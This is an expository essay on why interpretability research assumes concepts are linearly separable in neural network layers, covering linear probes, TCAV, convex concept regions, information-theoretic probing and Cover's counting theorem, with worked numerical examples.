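# Why concepts are assumed to be linearly separable inside neural networks, and what that assumption misses

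## Layers, concepts and separating hyperplanes

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. Training adjusts the network until the final output is right, but nobody chooses what the layers in between compute. Interpretability researchers try to find out. Many of their methods look for human concepts, such as "striped" or "mentions a country", in the numbers of a single layer. Most of these methods rely on the assumption that if the network has encoded a concept well, then in some layer a flat boundary separates the inputs that show the concept from those that do not.

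A method that can draw only flat boundaries will miss or misdescribe a concept that the network stores in some other shape. We therefore need to know what the assumption of linear separability claims, and then how often it holds.

### Points in latent space

Researchers study a layer by splitting the network in two. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) writes g for everything from the input up to the chosen layer and l for everything after it, so the network computes f(x) = l(g(x)). The activation vector of an input x is the list of numbers h = g(x) that the layer outputs. If the layer outputs 768 numbers, each input is a point in a 768-dimensional space, called the layer's latent space. Some latent spaces are far larger. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) gives 100,352 dimensions for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used image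 classifier, and up to 1,049,600 for newer image models. The same photograph has a different point in every layer, and a direction that is meaningful in one latent space need not be meaningful in another.

Concepts come from outside the network. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) defines a concept as any notion that natural language can describe and that people can attach to inputs as a label, such as rainy, wooden, green or a leg. The analyst specifies the concept with positive examples that show it (zebras and tigers, for "striped") and negative examples that do not (cows and lions). In practice, the concept then means whatever distinguishes the positives from the negatives. If all the striped animals happen to stand in tall grass, "striped" will partly mean grass. The negatives matter as much as the positives. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024)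 found that, for a skin lesion classifier, the choice of negatives could substantially change what a concept's vector meant.

### A flat boundary in numbers

A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs "yes" when the total, w·h + b, is above zero. Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and let w = (2, −1) and b = −1.

| Activation vector h | Concept present? | 2h₁ − h₂ − 1 |
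|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | yes | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 |
| (3, 2) | yes | 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 |
| (0, 1) | no | 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 |
| (1, 3) | no | 2 − 3 − 1 = −2 |

All four signs match the labels, so the concept is linearly separable on these points. The points that score exactly zero form the boundary, which here is the line h₂ = 2h₁ − 1. The vector w is perpendicular to that line. A step along the line, such as (1, 2), changes the score by 2 − 2 = 0, while a step along w raises it more than a step of the same length in any other direction. The general term for such a boundary is a hyperplane. With three activations it would be a plane, and with 768 it would be a flat surface of 767 dimensions.

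A linear probe is a classifier of this kind trained on a network's activations. The analyst freezes the network, records activation vectors for labelled examples, trains w and b on them, and tests the result on fresh examples. Two common measures are accuracy, the share of examples on the correct side, and the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The two measures can disagree. Suppose the positive at (2, 1) had been at (1, 2). Its score would be −1, which is on the wrong side, so accuracy would fall to three in four. But −1 is still above −2, the highest score among the negatives, so the AUC would stay at 1. Changing only the constant b, from −1 to 0.5, would put all four points on the correct side.

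Non-linear probes can learn boundaries other than hyperplanes. A kernel classifier scores a point by its closeness to stored positive and negative examples, so its boundary can curve around a cluster or enclose several separate regions. A small neural network can also learn a curved or disconnected boundary. *Non-linear SVM*, a documentation page for the scikit-learn software library, gives an example with 300 random points in a plane, labelled "yes" if exactly one of their two coordinates is positive. The "yes" points fill two diagonally opposite quarters of the plane, which no straight line can separate from the other two, but a kernel classifier can learn the pattern from the examples.

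### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) turned the linear probe into a tool for explaining decisions. It was meant to measure, for example, how much stripes matter when an image classifier answers "zebra". Much later work builds on this method, which has six steps.

1. Collect positives for the concept, and random images to serve as negatives. For some concepts Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures from a search engine.
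2. Run both sets through the network and record their activation vectors in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart.
4. Take the vector w perpendicular to the resulting hyperplane and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector, or CAV, written v below. It points towards the positives.
5. For an input x of some class k, such as a photograph of a zebra, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇lₖ(h)·v. This is the rate at which the network's score for class k changes as h moves a tiny distance along v. Kim and colleagues call it the conceptual sensitivity.
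6. Do this for every available input of the class. The share with S(x) above zero is the TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs").

The two-number layer can illustrate the last three steps. The vector w = (2, −1) has length √5, so v is about (0.89, −0.45). Suppose the rest of the network computes the zebra score as h₁h₂. The gradient is then (h₂, h₁), and the sensitivity is (2h₂ − h₁)/√5. Four zebra photographs with activation vectors (4, 3), (3, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 1) have sensitivities of about 0.89, 0.45, 0.89 and −0.45. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The sign of the sensitivity doesn't show which side of the hyperplane a photograph is on. The photograph at (3, 1) is well inside the striped half of the space, with a classifier score of 4, yet a small push towards "more striped" would lower its zebra score. The TCAV score also ignores the size of each sensitivity,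 so 0.45 counts as much as 0.89.

Every step after the second depends on the hyperplane. The third step searches for one, and the fourth takes the vector perpendicular to it. A curved boundary has no single perpendicular, because the perpendicular direction changes along the curve. Without one fixed vector, the fifth step has no common direction in which to push the activations, and the sixth has no signs to count. Crabbé and van der Schaar explain this dependence, and when they let a concept occupy a region of any shape, they also have to replace the TCAV score.

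*Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) adapts this method to concept functions that are smooth but non-linear. Such a function still has a gradient at every input, and the paper uses this local gradient in place of v. When the concept function is linear, the resulting measure has the same sign as the sensitivity of Kim and colleagues. But the gradient of a non-linear function changes from input to input, so no single vector represents "striped" across the whole layer.

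When no hyperplane separates the two sets, the training procedure returns the best one it can find, and the perpendicular to that hyperplane still gives a concept vector. Nicolson and colleagues note that the classifiers typically reach 80 to 95% accuracy, so they usually don't separate the two sets completely. Schmalwasser and colleagues skip the classifier and take the vector from the average of all the examples to the average of the positives, which exists whenever those two averages differ. Kim and colleagues recognized that even a random set of images yields a CAV, so they repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random negatives, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one case this removed the concept "dotted", which had scored high for zebras. The filter is sensible, but it tests whether the score is stable, not how well the hyperplanes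 separate the examples.

### What the assumption claims

Much of the recent literature calls this idea the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions in latent space. A direction plus a threshold gives a hyperplane, so the hypothesis is closely related to linear separability. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. It also found that people use the term to mean different things. In the strong form, all the features that a network uses are directions, which one good counterexample would refute. In the weak form, only some features are directions, and no counterexample can refute this because a defender can always reply that it isn't one of those features.

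Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general question of whether the hypothesis is true with claims that each specify one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. On their account, the feature is linearly encoded if there are weights W and a constant b for which the average error of Wh + b, as a prediction of the feature over that dataset, stays below a stated tolerance ε. For a yes-or-no concept, the average error can be 1 minus the accuracy. A tolerance of zero requires perfect separation, while the accuracies that Nicolson and colleagues report would call for a tolerance between 0.05 and 0.2. The researcher has to choose the tolerance, and a claim that a concept is "linearly represented" is incomplete without it.

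Changing any of the four parts can change the result. Lee and colleagues cite a small language model trained on records of Othello games, which Nanda and colleagues probed in 2023. Linear probes told black discs from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99% in a middle layer. The activations were the same in both tests, and only the feature had changed. For the dataset, Lee and colleagues cite an older example, in which adding and subtracting GloVe word vectors solved 75% of one set of analogy puzzles but under 30% of a larger set. The model matters too, because a result about one language model may not hold for its successor, which has different training data and perhaps a different architecture.

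The usual assumption does not specify a layer. According to Bai and colleagues, the CAV method assumes that a hyperplane separates the concept in at least one layer. Finding one such layer is enough to confirm this for a given model, concept and dataset, but refuting it would require failure in every layer. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers detect colours well at every depth of an image network, while their accuracy for objects and people rises in the higher layers. Failing to find "dog" near the input is therefore mostly a reason to try higher layers.

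*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) criticises the common practice of probing only the final layer, or of trying a range of layers and reporting the best. The best of a dozen noisy scores is likely to be high partly by chance, and it may come from the layer where positives and negatives differ most in surface form. A high score also doesn't show that the layer computed the concept, because many networks add each layer's output to a running total, so later layers carry forward what earlier ones computed. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) therefore picks the layer where the positives' average probe score rises most steeply, rather than the one with the highest accuracy, because the network is more likely to be forming the concept there.

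Even if linear classifiers failed to separate a concept at every layer, that would count only against the claim that the network represents it linearly. Yet researchers usually take poor separation as a sign that the network has not learned the concept sufficiently, as Schmalwasser and colleagues do, following Kim and colleagues. That inference already assumes that learned concepts are linearly separable. Lee and colleagues mention that in 2021 White and colleagues recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately with a kernel-based probe than with comparable linear ones, so the linear probes had missed some structure that was present.

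### Encoded and used

A probe can also mislead when it succeeds. If it predicts "striped" from a layer's activations with near-perfect accuracy, the layer encodes the concept, but later layers may not use that information. The network uses the concept only if its output depends on the encoding. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this gap to training the probe separately from the network, so the probe's score doesn't measure performance on the task the network was built for. Lee and colleagues also distinguish between forming a representation (from x to h) and using it (from h to the output), and they ask for different evidence for each.

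The TCAV score gives some evidence of whether a network uses a concept, because the fifth step of the recipe runs through l, the second half of the network. To test the score, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They estimated how much each network relied on the image itself from its accuracy on pictures without captions. All four relied mainly on the image for cabs, but their reliance on it varied for cucumbers, and the TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. This is encouraging, but the test covered few concepts, and a directional derivative describes only the response to a very small change in the activations.

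A more direct way to test whether a network uses information in its activations is to change them and watch the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a vision transformer, which keeps one activation vector for each image patch, plus a CLS vector from which it produces its answer. Their 12-layer model counted black shapes on a grid, from 1 to 10, without error. They copied vectors from a run on one image into a run on another, for example from an image with two shapes to an image with one, to see whether the answer changed from 1 to 2. They also trained linear probes to read the total count from single vectors.

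The two tests disagreed in both directions. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the CLS vector with over 90% accuracy, but copying that vector changed nothing until the final layers. In the final layers, a probe could also read the count with over 90% accuracy from the patches that contained shapes, but copying those patches had no effect. In the middle layers, the same patches gave the probe only a weak signal, but copying a single one could change the answer from 1 to 2.

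Huang and Chang saw these patterns in one copy of one small network, across 20 pairs of images. Because they used only linear probes, their last finding could mean that the patches in the middle layers hold a rough count, or that they hold a better one in a form that a hyperplane cannot pick out. The rough count seems more likely, since when the source picture had four shapes, the copied patches never raised the answer all the way to 4.

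Language models show the same gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested four models on relations between a category and its members. Linear maps recovered the parent category with accuracies from about 0.5 to 0.9, but in one model, Qwen3 14B, shifting the activations along the same directions often had little effect on the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features, to examine the probes. It ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's output responded to them. Many features with a large weight in the probe had little influence on the model's behaviour, though a smaller group mattered to both.

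## Reasons for expecting a region and for drawing it with a hyperplane

When a network uses a concept, its later layers respond differently to inputs that show the concept and inputs that do not. One argument for linear separability builds on this in two steps. First, the two groups of inputs must have activation vectors in different parts of latent space. Second, the boundary between those parts should be flat. The first step is almost a logical truth, though it establishes less than it seems to. Researchers give four main reasons for the second, most of which explain why a flat boundary would be useful to them.

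### Different outputs need different places

The layers after the chosen one compute l(h) from the activation vector h alone, so two inputs with the same h get the same output. A network that outputs "zebra" for one photograph and "cow" for another must therefore map them to different activation vectors.

This shows only that the points are distinct. We can also show that the concept has a region if small changes in h cause only small changes in the output. Suppose the later layers output at least 0.9 for every positive and at most 0.1 for every negative, and the output never changes by more than 4 per unit of distance. Then every positive is at least 0.8/4 = 0.2 away from every negative. The output also stays at or above 0.5 throughout a ball of radius 0.1 around each positive. The set of all points with an output of at least 0.5 contains these balls and none of the negatives, so it is a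 region for the concept, but this argument doesn't determine its shape.

The argument fails if the later layers receive information by another route. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) warn neuroscientists in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that a brain region may lie on only some of the paths from input to output, and the same is true of a network layer when connections skip past it. The argument also fails if the output doesn't depend on the concept. For example, a network that sorts animals by species has to distinguish zebras from cows, but it can do so without treating striped animals as a group.

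Even where the argument works, its conclusion is weak. Photographs of a cat and a dog already differ in their pixels. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make the same point about the retina, where any two images produce different patterns, although the patterns for cats in general are badly tangled with those for dogs. Given any finite set of distinct points, one can draw a tiny ball around each positive example and call the balls together a region, but that region would be of no use for classifying a new photograph.

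Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore set a stricter condition for counting a concept as encoded. They adapt a smoothness assumption from semi-supervised learning (training on partly labeled data). If two activation vectors are close together in a densely populated part of the latent space, both should be inside the concept's region or both outside it. Positives may then form several clusters with curved edges, but they can't be scattered at random among the negatives. A half-space is one of many shapes this allows.

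### Convex regions

In cognitive science, Peter Gärdenfors proposed more specifically that people's natural concepts occupy convex regions of a "conceptual space", whose dimensions are qualities such as colour, weight and size. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016), in *Spaces in the Brain*, give colours, tastes and vowels as examples. They argue that convexity makes categories easier to learn and helps people communicate. Convexity also fits the finding that people judge some members of a category to be more typical than others, since some points in a convex region are more central than others.

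If each concept has a prototype, and a point belongs to the concept whose prototype is nearest, then each concept's region is convex. A point h is nearer to prototype p than to prototype q exactly when 2(p − q)·h > |p|² − |q|². This condition is linear in h, so with two prototypes each region is a half-space. With more than two, each region is an overlap of half-spaces, which is still convex. For example, if the prototypes for cold, warm and hot water are 10, 30 and 50 degrees, "warm" runs from 20 to 40 degrees. That range is convex, but it takes two thresholds to pick it out.

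Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested for convexity in models of images, speech, text, wrist movements and blood cells. They took pairs of inputs that a model put in the same class and marked ten evenly spaced points on the line between the two activation vectors. They then ran each point through the remaining layers and counted how many the model still put in that class. For a second measure, they linked each activation vector to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path through these links between two members of a class, and calculated the share of points along it that belonged to the class. Convexity was well above the level for random labels in all five domains, and it generally rose after further training on the classes.

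Some of this convexity is built in, because the class labels came from a linear classifier on the last layer, and such a classifier always divides its own layer into convex regions. The results for earlier layers and the link to later learning are more informative. The model tended to recognise a class better after further training if the class had been more convex beforehand. But the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.24 for the two measures, so convexity accounted for about 5 or 6% of the variation. In *Peeking inside AI brains*, a university news item about a later version of the study, Jensen (2025) writes that the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn, which is a much stronger claim than these correlations support.

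Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, found that convexity in image models also correlates with how well the models agree with human behaviour. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) breaks the activations of the image model DINO into convex regions built from extreme points, and connects these points to Gärdenfors's prototypes.

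Evidence about classes doesn't necessarily apply to concepts. Tětková and colleagues note that the overlap of two convex regions is always convex, but their union often isn't. In a network that tells zebras, tigers, lions and cows apart, "striped" is the union of zebra and tiger. Crabbé and van der Schaar use this case to show that a network can separate its classes linearly without linearly separating its concepts. In the last hidden layer, the boundary between any two classes is flat because the output layer compares weighted sums. But zebras and tigers could still be in opposite corners of the space, with lions and cows in the other two. The training labels don't include stripes, so they don't require the two striped clusters to be neighbours.

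A concept can also occupy a convex region that no hyperplane separates from the negatives. Suppose the positives fill a ball of radius 1 around the origin, and the negatives are spread evenly through a shell between distances 2 and 3. A hyperplane w·h + b = 0 with the origin on its positive side has b > 0. Any negative h and the opposite point −h in the shell have scores b + w·h and b − w·h, which average b, so at least one of the two is positive. Every hyperplane that classifies the centre of the ball correctly therefore misclassifies at least half of the shell. The AUC of any linear probe is 0.5, no better than guessing, because both groups' scores are spread symmetrically around b. A classifier that used the distance from the origin would make no mistakes.

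Gärdenfors's account requires a concept's region to be convex, but not the space outside it. A ball is convex, for example, while the space around it is not. Similarly, "not warm" includes both cold and hot, which lie on either side of warm. If a region and everything outside it were both convex, the boundary between them would have to be a hyperplane. Getting from a convex region to a half-space therefore requires a reason to think that the absence of the concept is convex too, and none of the usual reasons for preferring hyperplanes directly provides one.

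### Simplicity

Kim and colleagues treat interpretation as a function from a vector space of network states to a vector space of human concepts. If the function is linear, they call it a "linear interpretability". Schwalbe explains that simple functions are appealing because an explanation shouldn't add much complexity of its own. If we needed a second deep network to find "striped" in the first one, we would have to explain the second network too.

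This worry is sensible, but it applies to opaque classifiers, and many non-linear classifiers are fairly transparent. In a latent space of 768 dimensions, a hyperplane is defined by 768 weights and a constant, and a sphere by 768 coordinates for its centre and a radius, so each takes 769 numbers. "Within this distance of a typical example" is barely harder to understand than "this weighted sum is above a threshold". And a linear classifier on the last convolutional layer of ResNet50 is simple only in form, since it has 100,352 weights and nobody can understand it by reading them.

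Neuroscientists face the same choice when they relate brain activity to features of a stimulus. In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should estimate a mapping's complexity instead of classifying it as linear or non-linear. They discuss three measures of complexity: the number of parameters, the length of the shortest description, and the number of examples needed to learn the mapping. They also point out that "interpretable" covers several goals. A researcher who wants to read off each feature's contribution needs a linear mapping, but one who only wants to show that a brain area reflects a set of features can use any mapping that predicts well on new data.

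### Vectors to compare, add and follow

A hyperplane has a normal vector, which can represent the concept. Several of the properties Schwalbe lists as desirable in a concept model depend on having such a vector. Researchers can compare two concepts by the angle between their vectors. They can add and subtract the vectors, as in the word-vector example where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". They can also take a derivative along a concept's vector, which is how the TCAV score works.

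Kim and colleagues also sorted photographs of stripes by how closely their activation vectors pointed in the direction of the CAV for "CEO". The top three showed pinstripes, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits. They also trained "relative" CAVs, which separate one concept from a related one, such as brown hair from black hair, instead of from random images. Relative CAVs allow a finer comparison, because the ordinary CAVs of related concepts tend to point in similar directions.

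These operations give an answer even when the vector describes the concept badly, as any vector for the ball in the shell would. Angles can mislead even when the vectors describe their concepts well, because nearly all pairs of random directions in 768 dimensions are close to perpendicular, with a typical absolute cosine of about 0.04 (1/√768). According to Lee and colleagues, this has weakened earlier claims that language models give unrelated concepts perpendicular vectors, since random vectors would have looked much the same.

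Derivatives have a subtler problem, even when the concept is perfectly separable. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a linear decoder can give a large weight to a measurement that contains no information about the target, because that measurement helps cancel noise. Suppose one unit outputs c + n and another outputs n, where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and n is unrelated noise. The difference between the units is exactly c, so a good classifier has weights (1, −1). But when the concept appears, only the first unit changes, so the activation vector moves by (1, 0). A derivative along (1, −1) also includes the effect of lowering the second unit's output, which does not depend on the concept. If the later layers depend heavily on the second unit, the derivative can even have the wrong sign.

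Without a vector, the TCAV score can't be computed, so Crabbé and van der Schaar instead use the share of a class's examples that fall inside the concept's region. If 45 of 50 zebra photographs are in the region for "striped", the score is 0.9. They can also measure how far the regions of two concepts overlap, so concepts can still be compared. However, the new score shows only that zebras usually carry the concept in that layer. It doesn't involve the later layers, so it can't show whether their output would change if the stripes went away. The vector method is better in that respect because it measures how the output responds to a small change along the concept's direction, although that direction is sometimes wrong.

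### What a single unit can read

The readout argument is based on how the network's own units compute. A typical unit computes the same kind of total as a linear classifier, w·h + b, and applies a simple function to it, most commonly the ReLU. The ReLU keeps a positive total and turns a negative one into zero, so a ReLU unit is active on one side of a hyperplane and outputs zero on the other. For a single unit in the next layer to be active for all striped inputs and no others, a hyperplane must therefore separate the striped inputs from the rest.

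The idea comes from neuroscience. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, describe object recognition as a problem of format. The signals from the eye contain the necessary information, but the patterns for different objects are tangled together, and the visual system has to untangle them. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that information is sometimes called "explicit" when a downstream neuron could read it out directly, and that success with a linear decoder indicates this. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* gives the usual intuition that linear readout works when the patterns for different concepts occupy regions that don't overlap. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a ball and the shell around it don't overlap, yet no hyperplane separates them.

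A network can detect some concepts that are not linearly separable in a given layer, because it has more than one unit and usually more than one further layer. Suppose it stores a concept as a magnitude, so that w·h is about 2 or −2 when the concept is present and close to 0 when it is absent. No hyperplane separates the positives from the negatives, because there are positives on both sides of the negatives. But one ReLU unit can compute ReLU(w·h) and another ReLU(−w·h), and a unit in the next layer can add them to get |w·h| and apply a threshold of 1.

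| w·h | Concept present? | First unit | Second unit | Sum | Next layer: ReLU(sum − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | no | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.5 | no | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −2 | yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

So the network needs two units and one extra layer to use the magnitude code. In the layer that contains those two units, the concept is linearly separable, with the boundary where their outputs sum to 1. The readout argument correctly implies that a hyperplane must exist just before the unit that signals the concept, but it doesn't show that one exists in the layer a researcher chose to probe. Also, not every concept needs its own unit. The animal network can go straight from four clusters to four species names without any unit signalling "striped".

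Single units need not be limited to half-spaces either. Kriegeskorte and Douglas mention that biological neurons could implement a radial readout, which responds to patterns near a stored one and would pick out a ball directly. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, note that most steps from one layer to the next in language models are non-linear, so a linear probe does not faithfully imitate the computation that follows the probed layer.

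In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova and colleagues find that linear decoders are too strict as models of readout, because real readout can be non-linear, and also too permissive, because a decoder can combine measurements in ways that no downstream neuron does. For example, in brain scans of the primary visual cortex, a linear decoder can tell which way a line is tilted partly from large-scale biases across the scan, which are distinct from the activity of the cells that respond to tilt.

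In an artificial network, too, a concept can be linearly separable in one layer even though no later unit can detect it. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50 has 100,352 activations, from 2,048 channels at each of 49 image positions. The network then averages each channel over all the positions, so everything after that step has to give the 49 positions equal weight. A CAV for the convolutional layer can give each position its own weight. If it detects a concept by a difference between the left and right halves of the picture, the averaging erases that difference.

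### Probes that compute the concept themselves

The last reason for using a hyperplane is to avoid false positives. A sufficiently powerful classifier could recognise dogs from raw pixels, but that wouldn't show that the pixels represent dogs in any interesting sense. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky report that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". A weak probe is supposed to prevent it, on the reasoning that if a hyperplane can separate out a concept, the network must already have done most of the processing needed to recognise it.

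Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject this reasoning. They treat probing as a way to estimate how much information a representation R carries about a property T, which is usually measured by the mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). H(T) is the uncertainty about the property without the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but apart from sampling error, a probe's average error on fresh data, measured in bits, is at least that large. Subtracting that error from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

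Suppose a concept is present in half of all inputs, so that H(T) is 1 bit. If a linear probe has an average error of 0.6 bits, the layer holds at least 0.4 bits of information about the concept. A kernel probe with an average error of 0.2 bits on the same layer would raise that minimum to 0.8 bits without contradicting the linear result. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best probe they can find, however complex. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer.

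Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, if their reply is right, probing with unlimited probes would reveal nothing about what a network had done. Processing can lose information but can't add any. If a layer of a language model gives every sentence its own set of vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Unlimited probes would therefore score the same on a trained layer of this kind as on the raw input. They suggest that probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all" in this sense, and call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

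Ease of extraction affected their own experiments too. They compared vectors from the language model BERT with a control that kept only the identity of each word, and estimated how much information each contained about parts of speech in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less of this information than the control, because one can work out the word from its vector. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages. In the other six, either the context added almost nothing or the probes failed to extract what it added, and we can't determine which from the estimates alone.

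I think Pimentel and colleagues are right about the quantity of information, but most interpretability researchers want to know about its form. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) acknowledges this mismatch. It ranks probes by their information estimates, although it mainly investigates whether the information is concentrated in a few units or spread over many. Answering questions about form requires some limit on the probe. Causal methods need limits too, because a completely unrestricted alignment map (a function that re-describes a layer's activations in terms of a proposed algorithm) can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

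A probe can be limited without being linear, though. One that draws a single sphere is non-linear but too simple to learn to recognise dogs from pixels. Researchers can also give a probe a control task with random labels to see how much it learns by memorising. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that this method is equivalent to the control of Pimentel and colleagues, provided that the control is random. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky point to description length, which measures how easily a probe can extract a feature rather than whether it can.

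### Convenience, truth and the linear representation hypothesis

Suppose a network stores "striped" as a ball inside a shell. A linear map would still be simple, vectors would still be easy to compare, and a powerful probe might still compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the network, but a hyperplane would get at least half of the shell wrong. These three reasons therefore justify hoping that concepts are linear, or trying a linear method first. Only the readout argument and attempts to derive linearity from the training objective give a reason to expect it. The readout argument covers only concepts that some later unit has to signal, and only in the layer just before that unit.

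Researchers can reasonably use linear probes without assuming that they will work. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky suggest treating the form of the probe as a hypothesis about the structure of the representation. On this view, a good linear fit is interesting because a highly non-linear network could easily have structured the representation differently. Kriegeskorte and Douglas similarly consider the narrowness of linear decoders a strength when the decoders succeed, because we then learn something about the representation's format, and a weakness when they fail.

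People often treat the linear representation hypothesis less cautiously. Lee and colleagues trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and the distinction between its strong form (all features are linear) and its weak form (only some are) to Smith in 2024. The readout argument supports at most the weak form because, as the magnitude code shows, a network needs little computation to use a feature that isn't a direction in a given layer. The weak form doesn't justify using a linear method for any particular concept, since that concept may not be one of the linear features.

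This seems to have deterred few researchers. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023, 149 in 2024, and 612 in total by December 2025. They also sorted a selection of the literature by how each paper used the hypothesis, with some papers under more than one heading. They list 11 papers with supporting examples, six with counterexamples, one that studies when the hypothesis holds, and 38 that assume it as grounds for a linear method. Only two of those 38 are also among the 11 with supporting examples.

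Lee and colleagues accept that the findings of those 38 papers still stand as observations about particular models and datasets. But leaving the assumption untested weakens the justification for the method, especially where nobody tried a non-linear alternative that might have given a stronger result. The evidence that such papers cite may also concern a different feature or layer. For example, the theoretical results apply to the final layer, while many of the methods that rely on them work on middle layers.

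## When a separating hyperplane comes free and when none exists

Geometry alone limits what we can learn from linear separability. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are examples, a separating hyperplane almost always exists, whatever the labels mean. If the positive and negative examples surround or straddle each other, there may be no separating hyperplane for a probe to find, however long it trains.

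### Counting the separable labellings

There are 2^N ways to label N points as positive or negative. Thomas Cover's theorem of 1965 gives the number of these labellings that a hyperplane can reproduce. The points must be in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to hyperplanes. In d dimensions, the number is then

2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

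where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already proved the version for hyperplanes without the constant b, which has one term fewer, and traced the proof back to the geometer Schläfli.

For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, no line can produce the two labellings in which opposite corners match and neighbouring corners differ. This pattern is called XOR ("exclusive or") because, with coordinates of 0 or 1, a corner is positive when exactly one of its coordinates is 1. The second labelling swaps positive and negative.

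Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time, as the square illustrates. Lines can produce all 8 labellings of the first three corners. For 6 of these, some separating line passes through the fourth corner. Shifting that line slightly can put the corner on either side, so each of the 6 yields two separable labellings of the full square. For each of the other 2, every separating line leaves the fourth corner on the same side, so each yields only one. The total is 6 · 2 + 2 = 14.

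The share of labellings that are separable equals the chance that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d heads. With N ≤ d + 1 points there are at most d tosses, so every labelling is separable. With N = d + 2, the condition fails only if every toss is heads, which corresponds to two inseparable labellings, as for the square. With N = 2(d + 1) there are 2d + 1 tosses, so either heads or tails comes up at most d times, but not both. The two cases are equally likely, so half of the labellings are separable. In the plane, this means 32 of 64 labellings at six points. At twelve points, only 134 of 4,096 are separable, according to a table in the course chapter *Linear Separability*.

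The drop gets steeper as the dimension grows, and *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes it as approaching a step. With 3,900 points in 2,048 dimensions, hyperplanes can reproduce over 99.9% of the possible labellings. That share falls to half with 4,098 points and to about 0.1% with 4,300.

### Sixty images in 2,048 dimensions

Suppose an analyst trains a linear probe on ResNet50's layer of 2,048 channel averages, using 30 striped images and 30 random ones. Requiring w·h + b to equal 1 on the striped images and −1 on the random ones gives 60 linear equations in 2,049 unknowns. If the activation vectors are in general position, these equations are independent and have a solution. The same is true for any other labelling of the 60 images, so a hyperplane can reproduce all 2^60 possible labellings, which is more than 10^18.

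We therefore can't learn anything about stripes from perfect accuracy on the 60 training images, because the analyst could have achieved it with labels from coin flips. The analyst has to test the probe on images held out of training. With coin-flip labels, the probe would get about 10 of 20 held-out images right, and would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

Lee and colleagues' definition of a linearly encoded feature has the same weakness. Any dataset of at most d + 1 examples in general position meets it, even with a tolerance of zero. Evidence that a feature is linearly encoded therefore requires either many more examples than the layer has dimensions or a test on new examples.

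With so few examples, the hyperplane is also far from unique. Sixty points span at most 59 dimensions, leaving at least 1,989 others. The analyst can add any vector from those other dimensions to w, adjust b, and get the same scores on all 60 images. Walker (2024) illustrates a milder version in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, using two- and three-dimensional data, where a classifier's loss stayed low while its vector rotated by a noticeable angle. So a concept activation vector depends on the training procedure as well as the examples.

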